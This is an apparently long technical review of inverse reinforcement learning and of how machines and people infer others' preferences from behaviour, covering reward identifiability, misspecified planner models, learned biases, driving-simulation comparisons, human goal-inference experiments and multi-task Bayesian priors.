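Two environments may not differ enough to settle the reward. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they don't if shaping the reward in each of them can lead to the same new function. The footbridge doesn't settle how much she values coffee, because every route still ends with a cup, so changing that value alters no choice in either environment. The observer would have to watch her somewhere she can go without coffee.

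When environments differ only slightly, lack of data becomes a problem again. Suppose the footbridge is open one day in a hundred, and she learns whether it is open only after turning left. Her expected gain from turning left is then 1.01 units under A and 0.96 under B. It would take about 8,000 walks for that difference of 0.05 units to be twice the standard error.

Observing a person under a deadline can sometimes replace observing her in a second environment. She plans differently with an hour left than with five minutes left, and if her wants stay the same, the change in her behaviour helps the observer separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which her behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Among other things, the observer must know what each final state is worth to her, and she must be able to reach every state.

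### Averaging the rewards that fit

Often nobody can rebuild the street, so the learner has to forecast from the old walks alone. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes planning with the centroid, or average, of the reward functions that fit those walks. Many methods instead pick any one that fits, with no evidence that it is the right one. Planning for the worst one can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute.

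Averaging over rewards requires choosing how to weight them, and a neutral choice is difficult. Lazzati and Metelli proved that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some behaviours more probable than others before any data arrive. They therefore average over a set with a different shape, which makes all behaviours equally probable at the start in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

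For a person who always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for each action she takes and 0 for each action she passes up in the same state. For the noisy choices that Cao and colleagues analyse, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability, which is their formula with V set to zero and the scale ignored.

Estimating the centroid can take few demonstrations. Suppose an optimal person visits 100 states, and each demonstration has at least a 10% chance of reaching any given one of them. If each demonstration also has at least as many steps as the environment has states, Lazzati and Metelli's theorem implies that 76 demonstrations give the exact centroid with 95% probability.

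However, the exact centroid is still not her reward function. On the street with the park, it assigns log 0.73 to turning left, log 0.27 to the hill and 0 to everything else. With the scale that reproduces her old choices, the forecast for turning left is still 73% after the footbridge opens. The centroid favours repeating old actions, and Lazzati and Metelli found the same in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid. When the arrow actions moved the agent the opposite way in a new environment, planning with the centroid tended to repeat the old arrows in the old cells. A person heading for a particular cell would have switched arrows. Predicting that she will repeat her old actions is a sensible default when nothing else is known, but it loses much of the benefit of inferring a reward function.

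### Preferences and planning in one record

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the woman turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They also assume the learner knows exactly what the person does in every state, so there is no sampling error.

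Every reward function then fits, because some planner turns it into her behaviour. Three of the combinations are almost absurdly simple:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever she wants.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action she takes, and her planner grabs the largest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for each action she takes, and her planner always picks the worst option.

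A reward of 1 for each action the person takes reproduces their behaviour without explaining it. This reward is also Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for a person who acts optimally.

Observing a person in new environments cannot show whether she tends to choose what she likes most or what she likes least. The noisy-choice rule depends only on the ratio U/β, where U is an option's utility and β is the temperature, and this ratio stays the same if the signs of β and every utility are reversed. A woman who hates coffee and tends to choose what she likes least therefore behaves exactly like one who loves coffee and tends to choose what she likes most, in every environment.

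When several explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any pair that fits her behaviour can generate it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three combinations above are close to that minimum because they need only a few extra lines. Reversing the signs of the true planner and the true reward also adds very little, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

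They also argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than these, because it has to state how strong each bias is and where it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Human judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person over time, which suggests that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine these details.

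This last step is weaker than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true account could be the shortest. But the argument still works if the sensible account is the same length as its opposite, because simplicity then gives no reason to prefer either.

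Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people judge what others want and where others go wrong every day, and often agree. Since observation alone can't justify these judgements, people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, would settle the rest. Even a small assumption can help. Within the noisy-choice rule, requiring β to be positive means that the woman picks what she wants more often than what she doesn't, which rules out the possibility that she hates coffee. But the learner then depends on the noisy-choice rule being right.

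### Growing confident in the wrong answer

A misspecified model is wrong for every setting of its parameters, so with more data the learner can only get closer to the least bad setting. Suppose the woman would like both coffees equally but has never noticed the near café. After ten walks to the far one, an observer who is certain she knows both cafés puts the odds that she prefers the far one at about 485 million to 1. An observer who allows a one-in-ten chance that she doesn't know both puts the odds at 3.5 to 1.

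Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecification in IRL, use the example of Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to write a paper and each day either works or relaxes. The effort of writing lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the observer has to infer how much she values the finished paper. An optimal agent would write it on the first day or never, so a model that assumes optimal choices with random noise lowers its estimate each day she waits. After six days it wrongly assigns a high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she writes the paper on the last day, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the model can explain the whole sequence only as noise. Nine days of data therefore barely change the estimate. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate discomfort and pleasure extra weight, never assigns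 a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

Wrong assumptions about what a person knows or can do have similar effects, and preferences are especially easy to misread from long plans. If a man does something boring for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that he loves boring tasks predicts 99% of his days correctly. A theory that identifies his goal but is slightly wrong about how he pursues it could easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most relevant to the reward, such as the one for day 100.

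### Learning the biases from data

If every fixed assumption about planning is partly wrong, the learner could try to infer how a person plans as well as what they prefer. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people in 14 × 14 mazes, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated six kinds of planner: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, two hyperbolic discounters, and two that misjudged how reliably their moves would work. Each kind was simulated with and without random noise, for twelve in total.

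Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which took a maze and a reward function as input and gave the probability of each move. Because of the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions. All their methods assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar mazes. One method is also given the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. It learns the planner from those mazes and infers the rewards in the other 1,000. Another method is given no rewards, but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

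The test measured how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. A separate test measured how often each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed.

| Planner used for inference | Reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
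| Network, assumes optimal choices | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes noisy choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, learned with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal choices | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Among the networks, both planners that learned the biases scored higher on average than both that used fixed assumptions. But a network plans only approximately, and for an optimal demonstrator this lowered the score by about ten points compared with exact planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the gain from learning the biases, though their averages suggest a more mixed result. The exact planner did better than the learned ones on all six demonstrators without noise, including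 the biased ones, but its score fell to 9% for the optimal demonstrator with noise. They did not report results for an exact planner built for noisy choices, which would have been the fairest comparison.

The network without a near-optimal start predicted moves better than any other method, even with the walls in new places, but the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since the planner and reward together predicted behavior well even though each was wrong. Someone who chose a method by its predictions would have picked the worst one for finding out what the demonstrator wanted.

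The method also required a lot of data: 8,000 demonstrations per simulated person, each a complete policy covering what the person would do in every square. For the method to work on a real person, that person would have to plan in the same way throughout. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

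A narrower theory of people's mistakes leaves less to learn. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that a person plans nearly optimally but has wrong beliefs about how actions change the state. For example, someone who skids on an icy road may have steered in a way that would have been sensible on a dry one.

Their algorithm watches a person do tasks with known goals and looks for the beliefs that would make her actions close to optimal. It then uses those beliefs to interpret what she does when the goal is unknown. A single known task is not enough, because any action would look optimal if she believed that every action leads straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation. Assuming that her beliefs are fairly close to reality also helps, if they are.

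In a simulated grid world, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to recover the rewards of a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs. IRL succeeded when it used the demonstrator's beliefs, learned from tasks with known goals. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. The tasks with known goals supplied information that more demonstrations with unknown goals would not have.

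Reddy and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags at one of nine possible sites. The algorithm estimated, from each person's unaided play, the physics under which that play would have made the most sense. The estimated physics were slower than the game's real physics. The software then inferred where each player was trying to move next and chose the action that would take the craft there under the real physics.

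With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but the study did not test whether these estimates lead to the right reward function for a real person, and nobody can check them against the players' actual beliefs. The help also slowed the craft by 30%, which alone may have made the game easier.

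### People who are still learning

A person's beliefs also change while the observer watches. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) compared simulated demonstrators who learn by trial and error with ones who choose noisily from a fixed policy.

A learner's changes of mind can be evidence of her preferences. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so we can't infer her taste in fruit from her choices. Someone who doesn't know it tries a button, gets an apple, and becomes more likely to press it again if she prefers apples and less likely if she prefers bananas.

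Watching a demonstrator learn can even distinguish between shaped rewards. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four reward functions under which a steady demonstrator behaves identically. After 500 demonstrations from the steady demonstrator, the observer had learned nothing about which reward was the true one. After the same number from a demonstrator who was still learning and acted with little noise (a temperature of 0.2), the observer was practically certain. The observer needs to know a lot for this to work, including how the demonstrator learns, what she expected at the start and which rewards each candidate function would have given her along the way.

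Demonstrations from someone who is still learning are of little use to an observer who assumes that the person's policy is fixed. In a 5 × 5 grid with 25 candidate reward functions, such an observer gave the true one a probability of 4% at the start and barely more after 181 demonstrations from a learner. The earliest demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them.

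Allowing for learning at all mattered more than getting the details of the learning rule right. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how much the demonstrator relies on the rewards she collects later in a trial rather than on her current estimates of them. When the true value was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

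## What is saved by assuming that people pursue goals

Assuming that a person acts to obtain something saves data in two ways. The learner estimates a few reward weights instead of a separate probability for every situation, and a planner can use those weights to work out what she will do in situations that never came up in the data. A learner that assumes nothing about how people choose can only predict choices like the ones it has already seen, but it avoids the serious mistakes that wrong assumptions can cause.

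Suppose roadworks add three steps to the woman's walk to the far café. Until now she gained 2 units by going there, so at β = 1 she went 88% of the time. With the roadworks she would lose 1 unit, so an observer who knows her reward weights predicts a 27% chance that she goes on the first day. A learner that maps situations directly to actions has no basis for this forecast. Even if route length is one of its inputs, the length never varied in its data, so it could not learn that a longer walk puts her off. The observer never saw her face a longer walk either, but assumes that each extra step reduces her reward by as much as the earlier ones did.

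Baker and colleagues contrast this approach with older probabilistic systems for recognising people's plans. Those systems required the probability of each action under each goal, which somebody had to supply in advance or estimate from a large set of observed actions. A planner computes these probabilities instead.

### Merging in front of another driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), used a driving simulation to compare learners that assume people pursue goals with learners that don't. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated person drives behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the person, who then slows down to make room. If it lets the person pass first, it loses time.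 To choose well, the robot must predict how the person would react to a move it may never have tried.

The simulated person plans five steps ahead and maximises a weighted sum of five features: keeping away from the other car, keeping away from lane edges, moving forward, accelerating and turning gently, and staying on the road. Swamy and colleagues tuned the weights until the driving looked natural. They also gave the simulated person the robot's plan, which they admit is a very strong assumption.

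The goal-based learner used the same features and the same kind of planning, so its assumptions were exactly right and it only had to find the weights. The black-box learners had to fit a neural network with three layers of 128 units and more than 32,000 adjustable connections.

| Learner | What it learns | Source of interaction data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-based | The person's reward weights, by IRL | Recorded reactions to a car driving at constant speed | Highest reward, least data |
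| Black box, off-policy | A network that predicts the person's moves | The same kind of recordings | No improvement |
| Black box, on-policy | The same | The robot's own driving, with the network retrained as it goes | No improvement |
| Black box, idealized exploration | The same | The robot's own driving, plus driving by a robot that already knows how the person reacts | Good merging, with about ten times the data |
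| Model-free | A driving policy for the robot, with no model of the person | Trial and error | Much lower reward, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The result for idealized exploration is slightly unclear. Swamy and colleagues write that the learner trained this way matched the goal-based learner's performance, but also that the goal-based learner earned the highest reward and that the idealized-exploration learner, on average, let the person pass before merging. The match was probably approximate. The idealized-exploration learner also had help that no real robot would have, since its extra data came from a robot with access to the true model of the person.

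The goal-based learner was ahead before it had any interaction data. Swamy and colleagues had first trained it and the black boxes on recordings of the person driving alone, which taught them basics such as staying in lane. These recordings had no examples of her reacting to another car, so the black boxes predicted that she would drive the same way whatever the robot did. The goal-based learner put some weight on avoiding other cars, so it predicted that she would slow down for a merging robot.

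However, someone driving alone reveals nothing about how much she minds being close to another car. The weight must have come from how the researchers set up the learner. They acknowledge that with a different starting point, and with data in which the robot never influenced the person, the goal-based learner would have looked the same as the black boxes that failed. Its advantage therefore came from its designers' correct guess that drivers avoid collisions. This guess required no data and is right for almost all drivers.

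The off-policy black box failed because it was trained on recordings that showed only mild reactions to a car at constant speed, while merging requires a strong reaction. Planning with a learned predictor makes this worse, because the plans lead to situations unlike those in the recordings. Even if the error rate per step is small, the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

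Collecting new data on-policy, the usual remedy, didn't help. The robot predicted that the person would not make room, so it never tried to merge in front of her and never found out that she would have made room. More driving of the same kind would only have confirmed its prediction.

The gap between the model-free learner and the others is harder to interpret, because only part of it can be due to the lack of a model of the person. Swamy and colleagues gave the other learners the physics of the cars, but the model-free learner had to discover it. They also chose its algorithm, proximal policy optimization, because researchers often use it as a baseline, and they note that more data-efficient algorithms exist.

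### Simulated drivers who break the assumptions

No real driver will match the goal-based learner's assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the simulated driver in eight ways. Three of these drivers planned differently: one couldn't see cars in her blind spots, one swerved away as soon as the robot angled towards her lane, and one planned only a single step ahead. Three had different preferences or limits: one cared more about distance to cars in front and behind than to cars beside her, one could accelerate and turn only half as hard, and one disliked having cars in her blind spots. A panicky driver was slow and stopped completely when another car came close behind. The researchers designed the last, an aggressive driver who tried to stay in front of the robot, to make the goal-based learner's assumption dangerous.

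The goal-based learner again did better at first with all of them. With enough data, the black box caught up in most cases but never overtook the goal-based learner. Swamy and colleagues used idealized exploration for the black box where they could, so a lack of relevant data doesn't explain this.

They attribute this to the robot's planner, which looks only a few steps ahead. When the aggressive driver approached, the goal-based learner wrongly predicted that she would slow down, so the robot merged in front of her. Merging was a mistake over the few steps the planner considered, but it increased the robot's reward over the whole drive because the robot did not get stuck behind her. With a more accurate prediction, the short-sighted planner would have held back and received less reward. The robot's reward is therefore a poor measure of how well each learner modeled the driver, and the goal-based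 learner's lasting lead is not evidence that it predicted people better.

Three other altered drivers happened to make the task easier. The drivers who planned one step ahead, panicked or had weaker controls all went more slowly, which left more room to merge. When Swamy and colleagues tested these three drivers with learners trained on the original one, the goal-based learner earned more than before. The black box did badly because its training had included no driving that slow. Both learners kept their original performance with the driver who disliked cars in her blind spots and the one who swerved early.

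### Why the two versions of the paper disagree

Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper under the same title in January 2019 and concluded that black boxes eventually dominate given enough interaction data. That version used a different task, in which the robot started behind the person and had to get her to move aside so that it could pass while leaving its lane as little as possible.

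In that task, the black box trained on on-policy data almost matched the goal-based learner on the original driver, but needed about a hundred times as much data. A robot that comes up behind someone will see her react whether or not it predicted that she would, so it was much less likely to keep making a wrong prediction.

The earlier version tested seven of the eight altered drivers, leaving out the aggressive one. The results depended on how far each driver departed from the assumptions.

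| Altered driver | Learner ahead at the end |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots | Goal-based |
| Swerves away early | Goal-based |
| Dislikes cars in her blind spots | Goal-based |
| Has weaker controls | Goal-based |
| Cares more about distance in front and behind | Black box, after 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead | Black box, after 500 samples |
| Panics | Black box, by a wide margin |

The first three changes hardly affected a car that the robot approached from directly behind, so they were not hard tests. The driver who planned one step ahead shows the trade-off better. With no data, both learners drove straight into her. After 250 samples, the goal-based learner had learned to change lanes to pass her, while the black box still hit her car. By 2,500 samples, the black box had learned that it could push her aside without fully changing lanes. The goal-based learner still changed lanes,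 because no setting of its weights could represent how she planned.

Swamy and colleagues later realised that most wrong predictions in the overtaking task still led to the right plan, so they designed the merging task to make predicting the robot's influence on the person matter more. But in that task the goal-based learner's errors happened to compensate for the planner's short horizon, which hid the advantage that a flexible predictor should gain with more data. They still expect black-box predictors to surpass goal-based ones in general if the data come from the right situations.

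In both versions, the goal-based learner did better with few samples, recordings alone were not enough for the black box, and goal-based learners performed better overall with drivers they had not trained on. How much data the assumption saves is much less certain, because the estimate fell from a hundredfold to tenfold when the task and the data collection method changed. Both versions used only simulated drivers. Those who broke the assumptions did so in ways the researchers had thought of, and real drivers may differ in other ways.

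### People inferring a goal from one path

Adults infer goals from very little evidence, and their judgements closely match a goal-based learner's. In the first of three experiments by Baker and colleagues, 16 adults watched a dot move through a simple maze with three places marked A, B and C. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of these places. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

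Every maze had a wall between the alien's starting point and goal B, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. If the alien walked around a solid wall, participants thought A and B about equally likely, since the shortest way to either led around it. If it walked around a wall with a gap, they rated B much lower after only seven steps, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Participants could only draw this conclusion from a path the alien had not taken by assuming that it chooses efficient routes.

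Baker and colleagues compared the ratings from 99 such animations with the predictions of several models. A model in which the alien plans noisily towards a goal that it occasionally changes had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, and a model with one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82. However, a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards reached 0.96, so most of the animations could not distinguish planning from this rule. The planning model and the rule differed when the latest steps fitted A and B equally well. Participants who had seen the alien walk around the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the simple rule they were about equally likely.

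In the third experiment, 23 adults saw between one and four complete paths by the same alien, then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. If the alien had made the same detour from several places, they expected it to make the detour again. A model that allowed for one stop on the way to the final goal had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgements.

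One of the other models was too rigid and the other too flexible. The model with one fixed goal had a correlation of −0.03 because it always predicted the direct route, and more examples could not have changed that. The model with changing goals reached only 0.54. It could account for any detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes and inferred little about where the alien would go next. To learn from four paths, an observer needs a prior that includes the right kind of goal and does not make every other explanation equally probable.

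The task also allowed strong conclusions from little evidence because it left few possibilities open. If three goals are equally likely at the start, an observer reaches 95% confidence in one of them once the path is 38 times as probable under that goal as under each of the others. A few well-placed steps can provide that much evidence, but estimating how much the alien values each place would take far more.

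### Inferring tastes from a single choice

Goals in a maze are simpler than preferences, because preferences come in degrees. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) studies how people use one choice to judge the strength of a stranger's preference. Its model inverts the noisy-choice rule and treats the value of an option as the sum of the values of its parts.

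One of their worked examples shows how much a single choice can reveal. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and the observer starts with a 40% probability that candy X is worth 2. The observer then sees one of these choices:

| Choice | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| X and A, over X and B | 40% |
| X and A, over B | 45% |
| X, over A | 51% |
| X, over A and over B | 56% |

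An observer learns nothing about X from the first choice, because both options include it. In the second, the chooser may have wanted A. The last choice is the strongest evidence of the four, but it still leaves the observer close to even odds. The odds could shift more if the range of possible values were wider, but one choice among candies is much weaker evidence of a taste than a long detour is of a goal.

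In the first experiment, 85 students each ordered 47 choices by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked X. Half judged choices between bags of candy. The other half judged choices between sets of electric shocks, and ordered them by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X. The rank correlation between the model and the average ordering was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. The model had no parameters fitted to the answers, and its performance barely depended on the exact prior.

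Jern and colleagues also compared goal-based and black-box learners on a small scale by predicting the orderings directly from up to ten features of each choice, such as the number of items taken and the number of options passed up. They fitted the features' weights on 37 choices, used five more to select the features, and tested on the last five. Correlations on the test choices averaged 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for the model that inverts a decision. A version that penalised large weights reached 0.85 and 0.88, almost closing the gap for shocks. For 21 of the 39 people analysed in the shock condition, a single feature fitted their ordering better than the model did. These people may have used a shortcut, though the best feature differed from person to person.

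The second experiment, with 160 online participants, tested a case in which two principles conflict. Lee takes a bag with candies X and A, passing up two bags of two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, passing up two bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more candies, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but so does Rachel's choice of a bag with nothing else in it. The psychologist Newtson proposed both principles in 1974 but gave no way to weigh one against the other. The model assigns Rachel a slightly stronger preference for X, as did the participants.

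A third experiment with 30 people tested whether observers expect others to choose perfectly. If they did, seeing someone make the same choice again would add no evidence, because a perfect chooser would always repeat it. Participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, as the noisy-choice rule predicts. (The journal published a one-page corrigendum to the paper in 2018.)

### Infants and children

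According to Baker and colleagues, earlier studies found that six-month-olds interpret simple human movements as directed at a goal, and that infants between six and twelve months extend this to moving shapes on a screen. These infants could infer the goal, the action or the obstacles when they knew the other two.

*Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by Liszkowski and colleagues (2006) with infants aged 12 to 18 months. An adult who was writing with a marker didn't notice it fall off the table. When the adult began to search, the infants pointed to the marker or fetched it, and ignored other objects. They needed only one episode to tell what the adult wanted and what the adult didn't know.

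For graded preferences, Jern and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Lucas and colleagues tested essentially the same model against children's inferences about 11 observed choices. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children assume by age five that people plan their actions to get the most utility. Liu and Spelke leave open whether infants' earliest understanding of others rests on the same assumption. An infant could expect people to take short routes without having any notion of how much effort a route takes.

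### Strong priors and accuracy

Baker and colleagues argue that inferring mental states from sparse behaviour requires strong prior knowledge, and their experiments take much of this knowledge for granted. The models assume that the aliens prefer shorter paths, tend to choose the options they value more, and make moves that have the effects they intend. The experimenters didn't tell participants any of this, but they did tell them that the aliens were intelligent and what their possible goals were, which an observer in ordinary life would often have to work out.

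These priors also shift with the task. In the second experiment, another 16 adults saw the alien's whole path before judging its goal at an earlier point. The best-fitting probability that the alien would change its goal at any step was 0.65, up from 0.25 in the first experiment. The instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have made participants expect less consistent behavior.

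None of these experiments shows that people's inferences are correct. The aliens had no wants beyond the paths the researchers had drawn, and the candy choosers were hypothetical. A correlation of 0.98 means that people reason much as the model does, but both could be wrong about a real person in the same way. For example, the noisy-choice rule treats a red bus and an identical blue bus as separate alternatives. An observer who uses it will therefore infer a stronger taste for driving when a commuter drives despite having both buses available than when there is only one bus.

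Priors about what others like can also be wrong. Jern and colleagues gave their model the same prior for every candy, but outside the laboratory people may start from their own tastes. Their paper cites Orhun and Urminsky (2013), who found that people's own attitudes to political candidates influenced their judgements of what other voters thought of the candidates, even when those voters had chosen differently. A prior based on one's own tastes reduces the data needed if the other person's tastes are similar, but otherwise it misleads.

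People also needed experience to acquire these priors, and an experiment's count of observations doesn't include it. An adult who infers an alien's goal after seven steps has already spent decades watching people pursue goals. The 2022 review describes a study of five-year-old twins in which environment explained more of the differences in theory-of-mind ability than genes did. Children with siblings at home tended to do better, as did children whose parents often talked about what people think and want.

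## Learning a prior from earlier tasks

In most of the methods so far, designers set the learner's assumptions, such as how noisily people choose or which features matter to them. A learner can also get its assumptions from data. If it has already inferred what twenty people want, or what one person wants in twenty tasks, it can use those results as a prior for the next person or task. The mathematics is the same in both cases, because each new person or task adds one more reward function. The naive learner in this section can infer rewards as well as the others, but it starts every new task without any information from earlier ones.

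### What a prior is worth

Suppose the learner must estimate one number about the woman, such as how much more she values the far café's coffee than the near one's. For simplicity, assume each observation gives this number plus random noise with a variance of 1. The average of n observations has a variance of 1/n, so a learner without a prior needs 20 observations to reach a variance of 0.05.

Now suppose the learner knows that among people in general this number follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². Its best estimate is a weighted average of m and the average x̄ of her own observations:

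$$\hat\theta = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + m/\tau^2}{n + 1/\tau^2}, \qquad \text{remaining variance} = \frac{1}{n + 1/\tau^2}$$

Statisticians call this pull towards m *shrinkage*. With τ² = 0.1, the remaining variance reaches 0.05 after 10 observations, instead of the 20 needed without the prior. The prior is worth 1/τ² = 10 observations, whatever the target variance. If people differed more, with τ² = 1, it would be worth only one observation.

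A prior can also make an estimate worse. If the woman's true value is 1 unit above m, the estimate after 10 observations is on average 0.5 too low, because the prior still has half the weight. This bias adds 0.25 to the expected squared error and noise adds 0.025, for a total of 0.275, compared with 0.1 without a prior. Researchers call it *negative transfer* when earlier learning makes a learner do worse on a new task than it would have done from scratch.

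| Observations | No prior | Prior, average person | Prior, person 1 unit from its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.017 |

For this woman, the learner needs 44 observations to get the expected error down to 0.05, more than twice as many as with no prior. Few people are this unusual if the prior describes the population correctly. After 10 observations, the prior makes estimates more accurate for everyone within 0.55 units of the mean, about 92% of people, and less accurate for the rest. It makes estimates less accurate for many more people if the earlier people came from somewhere else, such as a city where nobody minds a long walk, because the learner then misjudges nearly everyone in the same direction.

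### What it costs to learn one

The learner has to get m and τ² from somewhere. Suppose it has observed 20 earlier people 10 times each. Each person's average differs from m with a variance of 0.1 for real differences between people plus 0.1 for noise. The average over all 20 therefore has a variance of 0.2/20 = 0.01, which the learner should add to its uncertainty about the next person. It now needs 11 observations of her instead of 10, so the prior saves 9 observations per person compared with starting from scratch. The earlier data pay for themselves after

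$$\text{break-even number of new tasks} = \frac{\text{observations or demonstrations from earlier tasks}}{\text{number saved per new task}}$$

which is 200/9, or about 22 new people. If τ² were 1, it would take about 210. The formula charges the whole cost of the earlier data to the prior, so it is too pessimistic if somebody would have collected those data anyway.

The spread is harder to learn than the mean. With these 20 people, the estimate of τ² has a standard error of about 0.065, which is large for a true value of 0.1. A learner whose estimate is one standard error too low would treat the prior as worth 29 observations and rely on it far too much. *Empirical Bayes* has this risk because it uses the single prior that best fits the earlier data and treats it as certain. *Hierarchical Bayes* puts a prior on m and τ², called a hyperprior, and carries the remaining uncertainty about them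 into each new estimate.

Neither approach can learn a prior for something that behaviour never reveals. A learner that watches twenty people choose between the same two cafés can form a good prior over how much more people value one café's coffee than the other's, but not over how much they value having coffee at all, because that value is common to both options and cancels out of every choice.

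### Early multi-task inverse reinforcement learning

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, applied hierarchical Bayes to whole reward functions. In their model, each task's reward function and policy come from a common prior, and a hyperprior represents uncertainty about that prior. The learner infers the prior and every task's reward function and policy together, so a demonstration of one task also affects its estimates for the others through the prior.

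The experiment used small random environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical learner's reward got closer to that of the best possible policy. A learner that assumed one reward function for all the tasks slowly got worse, because it was averaging over a growing number of different preferences.

Learning a prior from earlier tasks is computationally difficult. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) calls the inference problem intractable even for toy environments, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf could only approximate the answer by random sampling. Their simplest sampler draws a prior, draws a reward function for every task from it, and weights the whole draw by how well it explains all the demonstrations together. If one random reward function in ten fits a given demonstration, only one draw in 10²⁰ fits twenty of them. A sampler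 that improves its guesses step by step works better, and they used one in their larger experiments.

A simpler prior assumes that people fall into a few groups and that everyone in a group has the same reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) takes this approach with demonstrations that aren't labelled by who made them or why. Its algorithm uses expectation maximisation (EM), alternating between assigning demonstrations to groups and inferring a reward function for each group. Whoever runs the algorithm has to choose the number of groups in advance.

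Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed that requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior that always gives some probability to a new group. Suppose the learner has sorted nine earlier demonstrations into groups of five, three and one. If the process's one adjustable constant is 1, the next demonstration has a prior probability of 50%, 30% and 10% of belonging to these groups, and a 10% probability of coming from a new reward function. This last 10% limits negative transfer because the learner can still infer a separate reward function for someone unlike all the earlier people.

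In one experiment, three simulated drivers with different preferences drove on a three-lane road. The error below is the reward a driver would lose by following the inferred reward function instead of her own.

| Method | Error on the original demonstrations | Error on a new demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Each demonstration alone | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, at most three groups | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most six groups | 0.89 | 0.82 |
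| Dirichlet process | 0.36 | 0.30 |

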